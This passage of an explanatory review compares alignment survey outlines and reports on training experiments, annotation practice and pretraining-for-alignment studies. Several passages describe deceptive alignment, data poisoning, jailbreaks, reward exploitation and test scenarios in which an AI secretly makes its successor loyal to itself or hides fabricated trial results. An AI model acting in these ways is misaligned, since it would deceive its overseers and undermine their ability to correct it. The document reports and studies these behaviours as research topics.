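| Training on long documents, another 50 billion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.9 |

Midtraining is a short phase with selected, high-quality data. In Olmo 3, it used less than 2% of the tokens and raised the math score by 36 points. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and step-by-step reasoning in it to prepare the model for later training. Olmo 3's base model has therefore already been trained on the kind of data that surveys discuss under SFT, and a comparison that starts with this base model would miss any benefit the instruction data already provided. The phase for long documents lowered the model's math score by about 5 points, and the 32-billion-parameter version's by about 8, so a stage can also harm abilities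 it was not meant to improve.

The Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report gains after each of the three steps, so each step helped when it followed the earlier ones. Because each step had its own dataset, these results don't show whether the data or the algorithm was responsible. The DPO step, for example, introduced a new loss and new responses together. A team could separate their effects by running SFT on just the preferred responses from the DPO data. If the scores rose as much as with DPO, the comparison with rejected responses would have added nothing.

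Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, so it is impossible to give each step a fixed share of the improvement. Suppose a model scores 60 after SFT, 64 after SFT and DPO, 63 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 70 after all three. DPO adds 4 points on its own and reinforcement learning adds 3, but together they add 10, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate gains. If we instead remove one step at a time from the full recipe, DPO appears to add 7 points and reinforcement learning 6. These add up to 13 because the 3 points that come from combining the steps are counted twice.

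The order of the steps also differs between models. According to the released checkpoints listed in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. A gain from DPO therefore means something different for each model, and a survey that puts both models' gains in one column should also give the order.

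Training settings also affect how useful a step appears. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates in alignment tuning than an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. With the old rates, SFT and DPO might have looked much less useful than they were. Ettinger and colleagues ran each step several times with different settings, so their results show what a step can achieve once its settings are tuned rather than on a first attempt.

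Another useful test is to remove the earlier steps. For the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They also removed training prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data. This matters because even meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones if the base model has already seen the test questions. Most open models are released without their pretraining data, so outsiders can't rule this out when a paper reports a gain from reinforcement learning.

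All these gains also depend on what the developers chose to measure. The overview comparing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think with nine other models uses 16 benchmarks for math, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. None tests whether the model refuses harmful requests or deceives users, so they can't show how a training step affects either behavior.

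## The question of what the model is aligned to

Before annotators can pick the better of two responses, someone has to define "better" or leave the definition to the annotators. Either choice settles part of the alignment target, which is what a model should be aligned to and whose judgment decides. The pipeline outline has no heading for the target. In their data chapter, Wang and colleagues go straight to ways of collecting data, without saying whose expectations the data should reflect.

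Developers decide much of what a model is aligned to through annotation guidelines, reward criteria and test rubrics. Even a single instruction to annotators can matter, as InstructGPT may illustrate. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and that the ball might knock the pumpkin over, crack it or obliterate it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because their guidelines told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Annotators may then have favored hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

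Reward criteria contain similar decisions. A program that rewards only correct final answers in mathematics gives no credit for a clear explanation. The choice of test rubric can also determine whether a behavior counts as a success or a failure. When told to write something toxic, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. This would score well on a rubric for following instructions and badly on one for harmlessness.

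### An empty word and two choices

The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used the term "empty signifier" for a word with no fixed meaning, which different groups can support while each gives it their own. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" works much like this. They found authors using it to mean fitting AI to people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations or values, and a few using it to mean preventing suffering or existential risk. Hardly anyone objects to alignment in general, but a team building a dataset has to make the word specific. They must choose which behaviors to measure and how, and therefore whose idea of those behaviors counts.

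The comparison is a little unfair to writers who define the term, such as Ji and colleagues. But a definition like theirs, which refers to human intentions and values in general, gives little help to an annotator comparing two responses.

Kirk and colleagues describe two choices that every alignment dataset involves. Its dimensions can be broad, as when annotators simply pick the better response, or specific, as when they judge a named quality such as honesty. Its definitions can be prescriptive, with guidelines that give everyone one meaning, or descriptive, with each annotator free to use their own. Together the choices give four kinds of dataset:

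| | Broad dimensions | Specific dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive definitions** | OpenAI's 2020 summarization data. Annotators chose the best summary, and the guidelines explained in detail what makes a summary good. | Google's data for the chatbot LaMDA. Annotators judged informativeness, safety and quality, with safety defined according to Google's AI Principles. |
| **Descriptive definitions** | Chatbot Arena. Users vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", with no account of what "better" means. | Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers interpreted both words as they saw fit. |

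The framework is good at identifying overstated labels. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit posts and their upvotes, and according to its documentation, upvotes correspond to helpfulness. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless classify the dataset as broad and descriptive, since nobody asked the Reddit users to vote for the most helpful post. They also found an early RLHF paper that called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, treated disagreement about summaries as noise.

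They don't call any of the four kinds better than the others. Broad dimensions can reveal qualities that the developers hadn't thought of, but they don't record why annotators made a choice, and they let annotators take shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer. Prescriptive definitions suit a company that wants to enforce one policy, and descriptive ones suit a study of how people differ. Not every quality needs a definition. They quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. Length is similarly obvious, but harmlessness needs a definition.

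### One pair of responses, four instructions

Suppose a user writes, "My father has just died, and my brother wants to serve drinks at the wake. Is that disrespectful?" A model gives two responses.

- **A:** "No. Drinks are common at wakes and help people talk, so let your brother go ahead."
- **B:** "It depends on your family's customs and religion. You could ask your relatives what your father would have wanted."

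Ten annotators compare them under one of four instructions:

| Kind | Instruction | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, descriptive | Which response is better? | A, if six of the ten like a direct answer |
| Broad, prescriptive | Which response is better? A good response admits uncertainty and allows for differences between cultures. | B |
| Specific, descriptive | Which response is more respectful, in your own view? | B if most of the annotators find alcohol at a funeral offensive, otherwise perhaps A |
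| Specific, prescriptive | Which response is more helpful? A helpful response answers the question in its first sentence. | A |

A team that trains with DPO would enter A as the preferred response under the last instruction and B under the second. Swapping the two responses leaves the rest of the formula unchanged but trains the model toward the opposite preference.

The same label can mean different things. A won under the broad, descriptive instruction because six people liked it, and under the specific, prescriptive one because it followed a rule about first sentences. A reward model trained on many labels of the second kind may favor blunt openings on medical questions too. If the team publishes only the prompt, the responses and the label, a later user of the data can't tell why A won.

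The annotators may also have had no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding a view, or made one up on the spot from the wording. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large change for what looks like data cleaning. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are right, though, since an inconsistent annotator may be careless or may be torn over a hard case.

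### What annotators are for

Designers who leave a definition to annotators may see them in any of three roles, which Coyne (2026) distinguishes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them. In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't, such as a medical fact or what their community finds offensive. In the authority role, annotators have some right to decide because they represent the public, whether or not the designers agree.

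These roles call for different quality control. A team that wants annotators to extend its own judgment should remove those who often disagree with it. If annotators are supposed to represent the public, removing those who disagree with the team defeats the purpose, and low agreement among annotators may accurately reflect disagreement among the public.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. He classes Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness as evidence, because Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement and hoped to benefit from "the wisdom of the crowd". Both companies collected judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a survey that lists only the criteria would make the two datasets look much more alike than they are. Kirk and colleagues' framework separates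 these two cases, but it would put authority and evidence about community opinion in the same category, since both leave the definition to annotators.

OpenAI's instructions could also be unclear about the role. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not specify whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suggests that such instructions partly explain why annotators in this field often disagree. He recommends separate pipelines for separate questions. For example, the company would decide on tone, while a representative group would decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. He admits that how to weigh the results against one another remains an open question.

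### How often papers state a target

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, checked how researchers in natural language processing specify socially desirable behavior. They took their papers from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and narrowed them down in stages:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All entries from 2022 to August 5, 2025 | 37,260 |
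| At least two matches with seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences, sociotechnical | 1,089 |
| Removal of ten automatically generated topic clusters, such as medical applications and code generation | 790 |
| Papers that three annotators judged to be about alignment | 497 |
| Papers with a social focus that deal with text only | 281 |

The main text describes the 37,260 entries as abstracts, but according to the appendix, 34,135 remained after entries without an English abstract were removed.

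The annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics, labeled each paper with the behavior it aimed for, such as safety or less bias. Dönmez and Falenska call this behavior the "alignment target", a narrower use of the term, and separate it from the value, moral judgment or social norm that makes the behavior desirable. A paper could have several labels. The most frequent label was "underspecified", which 69 of the 281 papers (about a quarter) received. Safety came next with 62, and cultural alignment had 33.

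Dönmez and Falenska also sorted the papers by how they framed alignment, using a program that groups abstracts by their vocabulary. The largest framing, with 75 papers, was alignment as preference aggregation and optimization. It combines a cluster of 39 papers on RLHF and reward models with a cluster of 36 on preference data and response ranking. Such papers generally use ratings as a stand-in for whatever values or norms led people to give them. Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers who have measured only general preferences not to call them "human values" without justification.

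The count of 75 is weak evidence about the whole field. The review covers one family of venues, so it leaves out the papers that introduced InstructGPT and DPO, which both appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Three of the seven keywords (feedback, reinforcement and preferences) are RLHF terms, which probably made papers on preference training easier to find. The review excluded "norm" as a keyword because it returned too many irrelevant papers.

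The annotators assigned the "underspecified" label from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed targets defined later in a paper. The agreement scores measure how consistently they judged whether a paper was about alignment and whether it had a social focus, but not how consistently they labeled its target. On the other hand, the 281 papers they labeled for targets had a visible social focus, and a stated target should be easiest to find in such papers. They did not label targets in the 206 purely technical papers on alignment.

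Better evidence comes from Dönmez and Falenska, who closely read all the papers in the clusters on values, morals and culture. Some papers used established social science theories and matching questionnaires. Others used the word "values" for almost anything they could optimize, from feedback signals to lists of rules.

### Are the methods neutral?

A survey of alignment methods can still reasonably treat the target as an input, just as a book on building bridges doesn't have to settle which towns deserve one. The same DPO program could train a model on each of the four versions of the wake example. Coyne found that the papers introducing DPO and some related methods fit any of his three roles, because they take the preference data as given.

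Ouyang and colleagues defended RLHF the same way. They aimed to show that the technique could align a model to a particular group for a particular application, and they did not claim that their researchers, annotators or customers were the right source of preferences. This defense also has a practical advantage, since groups with opposite values can use the same survey.

But it would fail if common technical choices, such as the data format, the aggregation rule and the judge, made some targets easier to reach than others.

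A comparison between two responses records which is better but not whether either is acceptable. This works well for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity, but poorly for prohibitions. If both responses give forbidden advice, the annotator still has to choose one, and DPO then makes that one more likely relative to the other. Chatbot Arena has a button for "both are bad", but the DPO loss has no term for it. For prohibitions, it works better to ask annotators whether a response broke a particular rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", as researchers at DeepMind did.

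Aggregating annotators' preferences can almost eliminate the minority's preferred response from a model's output. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, no other responses are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is then higher than B's by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective writes A 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes A 99.98% of the time. SFT on each annotator's preferred response would teach the model to write A 70% of the time and B 30%.

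If the target is the designers' own judgment and the 30% are mistakes, the stronger result is what the designers want. If the target is to represent the annotators, nearly a third of them have lost their influence on the answer. Majority rule can still be a fair way to settle a dispute, as Coyne notes, particularly when people vote on many issues and aren't always in the minority. But a team has to justify majority rule, not just adopt it through a default setting of β. One alternative is jury learning, in which a model predicts how each annotator would judge, and the developer chooses which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion.

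An LLM judge also applies standards of its own. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, LLM judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were short or ungrammatical, which favors polish over accuracy as the target. When a prompt asks a judge which response is less harmful without defining harm, the judge's standard comes largely from its pretraining data. That standard may be close enough for obvious cases, but it is a poor guide to what a particular community finds offensive unless someone checks it against the judgments of that community's members.

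The reply therefore holds well for LoRA, which saves memory regardless of what the data contain, and fairly well for the SFT loss. It is weaker for a single reward model trained on preference pairs, which favors targets that everyone can rank on one scale. It fails for judges and benchmarks, which can't produce a score without some standard of good behavior. A methods survey can still leave the choice of target to its readers if it identifies which targets each method handles badly.

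### Questions for each stage

The questions below apply to any alignment paper and to the entries in a survey's tables. InstructGPT is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues openly discussed whom they were aligning their model to.

| Stage | Question | Answer for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who chose the prompts? | Mostly OpenAI's customers, from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees |
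| Data | Who decided what "better" means? | The researchers, in written instructions and a shared chat room for difficult cases |
| Data | Who gave the labels? | Paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia |
| Training | What happens to disagreement? | One reward model learns from every contractor's rankings, which merges their differences into a single score |
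| Training | What can't the reward take into account? | The setting in which someone will read the answer, which the contractors couldn't see |
| Evaluation | Whose standard does the test apply? | The contractors' ratings, and for toxicity also the scores of an automatic classifier |
| Evaluation | Who is affected but has no say? | People who use the model's output, or live with its effects, without being OpenAI customers |

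## Pretraining, deployment and governance in longer outlines

The Huawei survey starts with a finished base model and stops once someone has graded the tuned model's answers. Three longer surveys cover more of what happens before and after, and each follows a different order. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, sort the research by where a model's objective can go wrong. Ji and colleagues alternate between training a system and checking it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, follow a model from its first data to its commercial use. (Their first author, Kun Wang, is not the Wang of the Huawei survey.)

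| Survey | Main headings | What determines the order |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2023 | Data collection; training; evaluation | The steps of SFT and RLHF |
| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Outer alignment; inner alignment; mechanistic interpretability; attacks; evaluation | The points where an objective can fail, then ways to inspect and test the result |
| Ji and colleagues, revised February 2024 | Learning from feedback; learning under distribution shift; assurance; governance | A cycle of training ("forward alignment") and checking ("backward alignment") |
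| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Data; pretraining; post-training; editing and unlearning; deployment; commercial use | The life of a model's parameters, from the first training data until they are fixed and in use |

### Outer and inner alignment

Before training, developers have to turn what they want into a loss or a reward. Outer alignment means that this loss or reward matches what people value. Inner alignment means that the model learns to pursue that objective rather than a different one that also scored well during training.

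Ji and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure from the video game CoinRun. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward. A pipeline outline could describe the levels under data and the failed test under evaluation, but it has no heading for the goal the agent learned.

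Shen and colleagues observe that earlier reviews dealt mostly with outer alignment. That is true of the Huawei survey, and most of its training methods would fit into one branch of Shen and colleagues' outline, non-recursive oversight, which depends on people being able to judge the model's answers. The other branch, scalable oversight, contains proposals for supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge unaided. In debate, for example, models argue for and against an answer, and a person decides which side was more convincing. Another proposal is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Nobody knows what the men's 100-meter record will be in 2050, but the record time can only fall, so if a model predicts a slower record for 2050 than for 2040, at least one of those predictions must be wrong.

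Many of these proposals were untested in 2023, and Shen and colleagues deliberately included ideas that no one had yet applied to language models. A survey that collects datasets, training methods and benchmarks can include little about an idea that hasn't produced any of them. This matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model knows its training objective and pretends to share it so that the developers won't change the model. Such a model would score well on an ordinary benchmark, which is one reason developers now test for deception separately before release.

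Shen and colleagues also classify familiar methods differently. They put Constitutional AI and Dromedary under scalable oversight because both use a few human-written principles to guide a model in producing a large amount of training data. Their evaluation chapter has headings for factuality, ethics, toxicity, and stereotypes and bias, so invented facts and bias, two of the problems the Huawei survey opens with, finally get their own headings.

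A longer outline can omit topics that a shorter one covers. Shen and colleagues have no chapter on data collection or governance. They admit that their definition of alignment is somewhat imprecise because it refers to human values without specifying them.

### Training and checking as a cycle

Ji and colleagues divide the field into two halves. One of them, forward alignment, is the attempt to make a system aligned by learning from feedback and by preparing the system for conditions that differ from training. The CoinRun failure is a problem of differing conditions. One remedy is adversarial training, which adds difficult cases to the training data.

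Backward alignment begins with assurance, which means gathering evidence of whether the attempt to align a system worked. Assurance includes safety evaluations, interpretability and checks on whether the system complies with human values, and continues throughout the system's life. Governance comes next and covers what governments, companies and third parties do to manage the risks. The governance chapter has separate headings for international governance and for models that anyone can download, which are difficult to govern because a developer can't recall a copy.

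In the Huawei survey, evaluation comes last and produces a score. When the halves are joined in a cycle, the result is also a reason to revise what developers require of the next system or to restrict the present one. Someone must have the authority to impose such a restriction, so governance follows from assurance.

### What "full stack" covers, and for whom

Wang and colleagues keep the production order and extend it in both directions. Their data chapter covers data for pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. They give pretraining its own chapter and divide deployment into plain language models and agents with tools and memory. They also discuss how to restore a model's safety after something has damaged it.

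They cover safety, which is wider than alignment in some respects. One topic is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer will collect it. They cite work in which poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that persisted after extensive fine-tuning. Another topic is privacy, since a model may memorize someone's personal details during pretraining and repeat them to a stranger. Both problems can arise even when the developer has chosen a good objective, and a survey limited to SFT and RLHF would probably miss them.

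To show what their survey adds, Wang and colleagues compare it with 25 earlier surveys of language models and agents, marking which of six stages each one covers. Counting the ticks in their table gives these totals:

| Stage | Earlier surveys marked as covering it (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Deployment | 19 |
| Fine-tuning | 16 |
| Evaluation | 15 |
| Data | 7 |
| Pretraining | 6 |
| Model editing | 6 |

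Few of the 25 surveys are marked for pretraining, which supports the complaint that surveys neglect it. Only three are marked for both pretraining and deployment, and only three for all of data, fine-tuning and evaluation, the nearest equivalents of the Huawei headings. The pipeline outline is therefore less typical of general language model surveys than of alignment surveys.

The high figure for deployment is misleading. Five of the 19 surveys deal only with agents, and all five have a tick for deployment but none for any training stage. Wang and colleagues use "deployment" mainly for attacks on a finished model, defenses against them, and tests of both. A survey of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, can get this tick without discussing how a company should respond to an accident.

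Wang and colleagues also filled in the row for their own survey, which is the only one with all six ticks. The next highest has five. The perfect score is not surprising, because they chose the columns to match their own idea of a model's life. The table has no column for governance, where the survey by Ji and colleagues might have scored well. It omits that survey and the Huawei survey.

A tick also doesn't show how thoroughly a survey covers a stage. The 2023 row for "Shen et al.", presumably the survey on outer and inner alignment, has a tick for model editing. That survey's table of contents has no heading for the topic, although its interpretability chapter mentions editing individual neurons. The table is useful for finding surveys that may discuss a stage, but not for deciding which survey is better.

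### Does pretraining still matter after alignment tuning?

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that alignment tuning doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier about how to behave, so an alignment survey that begins with the base model may leave out part of what shapes its behavior.

*Alignment Pretraining* has the clearest comparison, between four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its documents about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO.

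Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Documents about AI in pretraining | Before alignment tuning | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
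| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Added examples of bad behavior | 51% | 21% |
| Added examples of good behavior | 9% | 9% |

Even after tuning and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining data chose the misaligned action almost four times as often as the one with added good examples. The difference was similar on a second set of questions for which the researchers had generated no documents (31% compared with 7%). A survey that described only the SFT and DPO would give these two models identical entries.

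In the third row of the table, examples of bad behavior made the base model slightly worse, but after tuning it did better than the model trained on ordinary data. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests one possible explanation, that a model that has seen a lot of bad behavior represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. If so, a chapter on pretraining can't simply sort documents into good and bad, because their effect depends on the training that follows. The timing also mattered. When the researchers added the bad examples only in midtraining, the tuned model chose the misaligned action 42% of the time.

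The models were small, they were tested on questions with two options, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Answering such questions is very different from behaving well as an agent over several hours. The extra documents also lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added something closer to demonstrations. They had a language model insert a comment into each of about 10% of their pretraining documents, split evenly by number of tokens between harmful and harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and responded to the text in the first person, following a written list of values. A special token marked the start of each comment and later introduced the assistant's answers, so the model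 could connect the two.

One experiment tested whether these comments must be present from the start. One model saw them throughout pretraining, while another saw the same comments only at the end. Both then had identical SFT. The test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients could keep taking it. The early start reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than the late one with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points more with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

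That increase is striking, but the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the larger model was also trained on more tokens. The advantage also depended on the SFT data. Minder and colleagues normally fine-tuned on answers written according to the same values, and the benefits shrank when they used the original answers to the same prompts. For resisting jailbreaks, adding the comments late worked at least as well as adding them early.

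Experiments on timing have produced different results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the misalignment rate was about 9% both for models given good examples throughout pretraining and for models given them only in a final 1% of training. One possible reason is that those documents closely resembled the test scenarios, while the comments of Minder and colleagues had to carry over to a less familiar kind of problem. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers and added examples of refusals, starting at different points in the pretraining of 1.7-billion-parameter models. With ordinary text generation, the safest models after instruction tuning were those given this material starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a generation method that discards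 continuations the model itself flags as harmful, starting at the beginning was best. The best time to start can therefore depend on how the developer plans to run the finished model.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on early training. Its experiments used models of up to 110 billion parameters and were set in an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The researchers trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

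When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, so the documents had determined its choice where the fine-tuning data did not. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples of choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%. They give the size of those 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, both tiny compared with the 190 million tokens of midtraining.

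Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that clearly favored the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. In the largest model, midtraining on all seven raised obedience to the two rules not demonstrated from 19% to 53%. They mostly ran each condition once, in a simple setting, and say that companies may have better methods. But they also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) for the finding that such effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

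Other results are more favorable. In experiments described on the Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic midtrained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the intended behavior before fine-tuning them on examples of it. With 1,250 to 80,000 examples, these models misbehaved less as agents than models that were only fine-tuned.

Pretraining can affect a model's behavior after alignment tuning, sometimes greatly, but the effect may not survive a conflict with later data. That justifies giving pretraining its own heading, but not treating it as a substitute for careful post-training. Less evidence was available for a survey in 2023, but Sam and colleagues cite a study from that year in which models of about 100 million parameters produced less toxic text when human preferences were part of pretraining than when they were added afterwards. The computing required also limits what researchers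 can publish. Each main training run for *Alignment Pretraining* used about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, which are processors made for AI.

### After the last test

An outline that runs from data to training to evaluation describes building a model once, but companies don't work that way. The customer prompts behind InstructGPT and the ShareGPT conversations both came from people using released models. Deployment was producing training data before surveys adopted this outline, but a survey that lists these sources under "data" hides that origin.

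The sequence of data, training and evaluation leaves out monitoring, which is needed because some failures are too rare for a test to find. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice about combining medicines in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 similar conversations has a 97% chance of finding no example. If people then start a million conversations a day, the assistant will give about ten dangerous answers daily. Larger tests help, but at that rate the developer will learn about the problem mainly by watching how people use the model and making it easy for them to report harm.

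Once a report arrives, the developer has several decisions to make that don't belong to any one stage. These include whether to use the conversation as a training example, a new test question or both, whether to withdraw the model in the meantime, and whether to warn the people who received the same advice. In the cycle of Ji and colleagues, the technical work returns to forward alignment and the other decisions belong to governance. The Huawei outline ends before the stage at which reports arrive.

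Retraining is another difficulty, because an evaluation applies only to the version that was tested. In the dispatch experiment, the model whose fine-tuning data included the 2% of conflicting examples chose very differently from the one without them. Yet when Baines and colleagues asked about the charter in ordinary chat, both models could state the rules, and their answers favored rules over profit at similar rates. A company that made this small change to a released model and repeated only its chat tests would miss the change in behavior. A survey that covers retraining could explain which tests to repeat and add cases in which the model has to act.

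Customers who change a model can also affect its safety unintentionally. Earlier work had found that training on even harmless data could weaken refusals, so Sam and colleagues tested their models again after training them on school mathematics. The developer's original evaluation can't cover every dataset a customer may use later.

An outside audit requires someone other than the developer. The three-stage outline can include human annotators and LLM judges, but the developer normally employs or runs them and decides which model they assess and how to respond to a bad result. An auditor needs access that the developer doesn't completely control and a way to ensure that the findings have consequences. These are institutional problems that better benchmarks can't solve.

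Wang and colleagues go further than the Huawei survey by including chapters on deployment and commercial use, but their order is still mostly linear. They introduce editing and unlearning, which change or remove particular knowledge, as ways to update models already in real-world use. Yet the chapter on these methods comes before the deployment chapter, which begins once the parameters are fixed. A developer who wants to remove a private address from a released model therefore has to look in the chapter before the one on deployment.

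### The price of a longer outline

The extra chapters make surveys harder to compare with one another. A reader who wants to know what four surveys say about a topic has to look in different places:

| Topic | Huawei | Shen and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training | Outer alignment | Learning from feedback | Post-training |
| Evaluation | Own chapter | Own chapter | Part of assurance | Parts of post-training and deployment |
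| Interpretability | No main heading | Own chapter | Part of assurance, and also one of the four objectives | No main heading |
| Governance | No main heading | No main heading | Own chapter | Partly under commercial use |

The wider headings also overlap more. Wang and colleagues discuss filtering harmful text out of pretraining data in the chapter on data, and again as one of the two main topics of the chapter on pretraining. They acknowledge that editing and unlearning have a lot in common, but separate them to make the survey easier to read.

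Separating outer from inner alignment causes a deeper problem, because researchers find it hard to assign actual failures to one or the other consistently, as Shen and colleagues admit. If a model pursues the wrong goal, one researcher may blame the way it learned, and another may say that a better objective would have ruled that goal out. Ji and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a model that is meant to be harmless but sometimes gives harmful details. If annotators would have given those answers low scores, the model has learned the wrong goal. If they had rewarded such answers for being helpful, the model is exploiting a flawed reward. The harmful text may be the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether the failure belongs under outer or inner alignment without knowing how annotators scored similar answers.

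Stages also overlap, as in RAFT and Constitutional AI, but a reader can usually tell which stage a paper belongs to by checking what it changed from its baseline. The same check works for pretraining experiments. A reader would place the main comparison by Minder and colleagues under pretraining, because the two models had the same comments and the same SFT and differed only in when the comments appeared. Deciding whether the early comments improved outer or inner alignment would require knowing what goal each model had learned, and the experiment measured only the models' choices.

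## How the pipeline came to define alignment work

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT explains its method with a diagram of three steps (SFT, a reward model and PPO). The diagram became so familiar that Lambert prints his own version twice in his textbook. Ouyang and colleagues took the procedure from earlier work on summarizing text and on continuing it in a given style. They claimed only that the procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, not with "human values" in any broader sense.

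The results gave other researchers good reason to copy the method. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, a similar collection of older language tasks. Against a baseline trained on the contractors' demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, the FLAN model about 30%, and the T0 model 27%.

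### From three steps to three chapters

The Huawei survey tells the same history in its introduction and then sorts the parts of the recipe by type of activity:

| Part of the InstructGPT work | Where the Huawei survey covers it |
|---|---|
| Collecting demonstrations (step 1) | Data |
| Fine-tuning on them (step 1) | Training |
| Collecting comparisons (step 2) | Mostly training |
| Training the reward model (step 2) | Training |
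| Optimizing the policy (step 3) | Training |
| Testing the result (not a step) | Evaluation |

Wang and colleagues separated collecting data from training within each step, and gave evaluation its own chapter. Ouyang and colleagues had also tested their models, mainly by having contractors rate answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. But they did this to check their method, and it does not appear in the diagram. Wang and colleagues also covered techniques that OpenAI had not needed, such as using stronger models to write instructions and training with less memory.

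Some data collection depends on earlier training, but someone who knew only the survey's headings would expect a team to finish collecting data before it started training. Contractors can compare a model's answers only after the model exists, so the second round of data collection has to follow the first round of training. Steps 2 and 3 can also repeat, with new comparisons of the current policy's answers used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had been through SFT only, but some came from models already trained with PPO.

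Wang and colleagues may have taken the order of their headings from the way papers in the field are organized, rather than from the diagram. After a short overview, the methods section of the InstructGPT paper describes the prompts and the contractors, then the training, and then the evaluation. Papers that train a model for almost any purpose use this order, because readers need to know what the data were to understand the training.

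### Alignment becomes a phase

ChatGPT was released between the InstructGPT paper and the Huawei survey, and the literature grew quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average number of arXiv papers with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day before the release to 8.58 a day afterwards, or more than 3,000 a year. Newcomers needed a guide to this work, and Zhao and Zhou's survey has served as one ever since. It reached its eighteenth version in March 2026.

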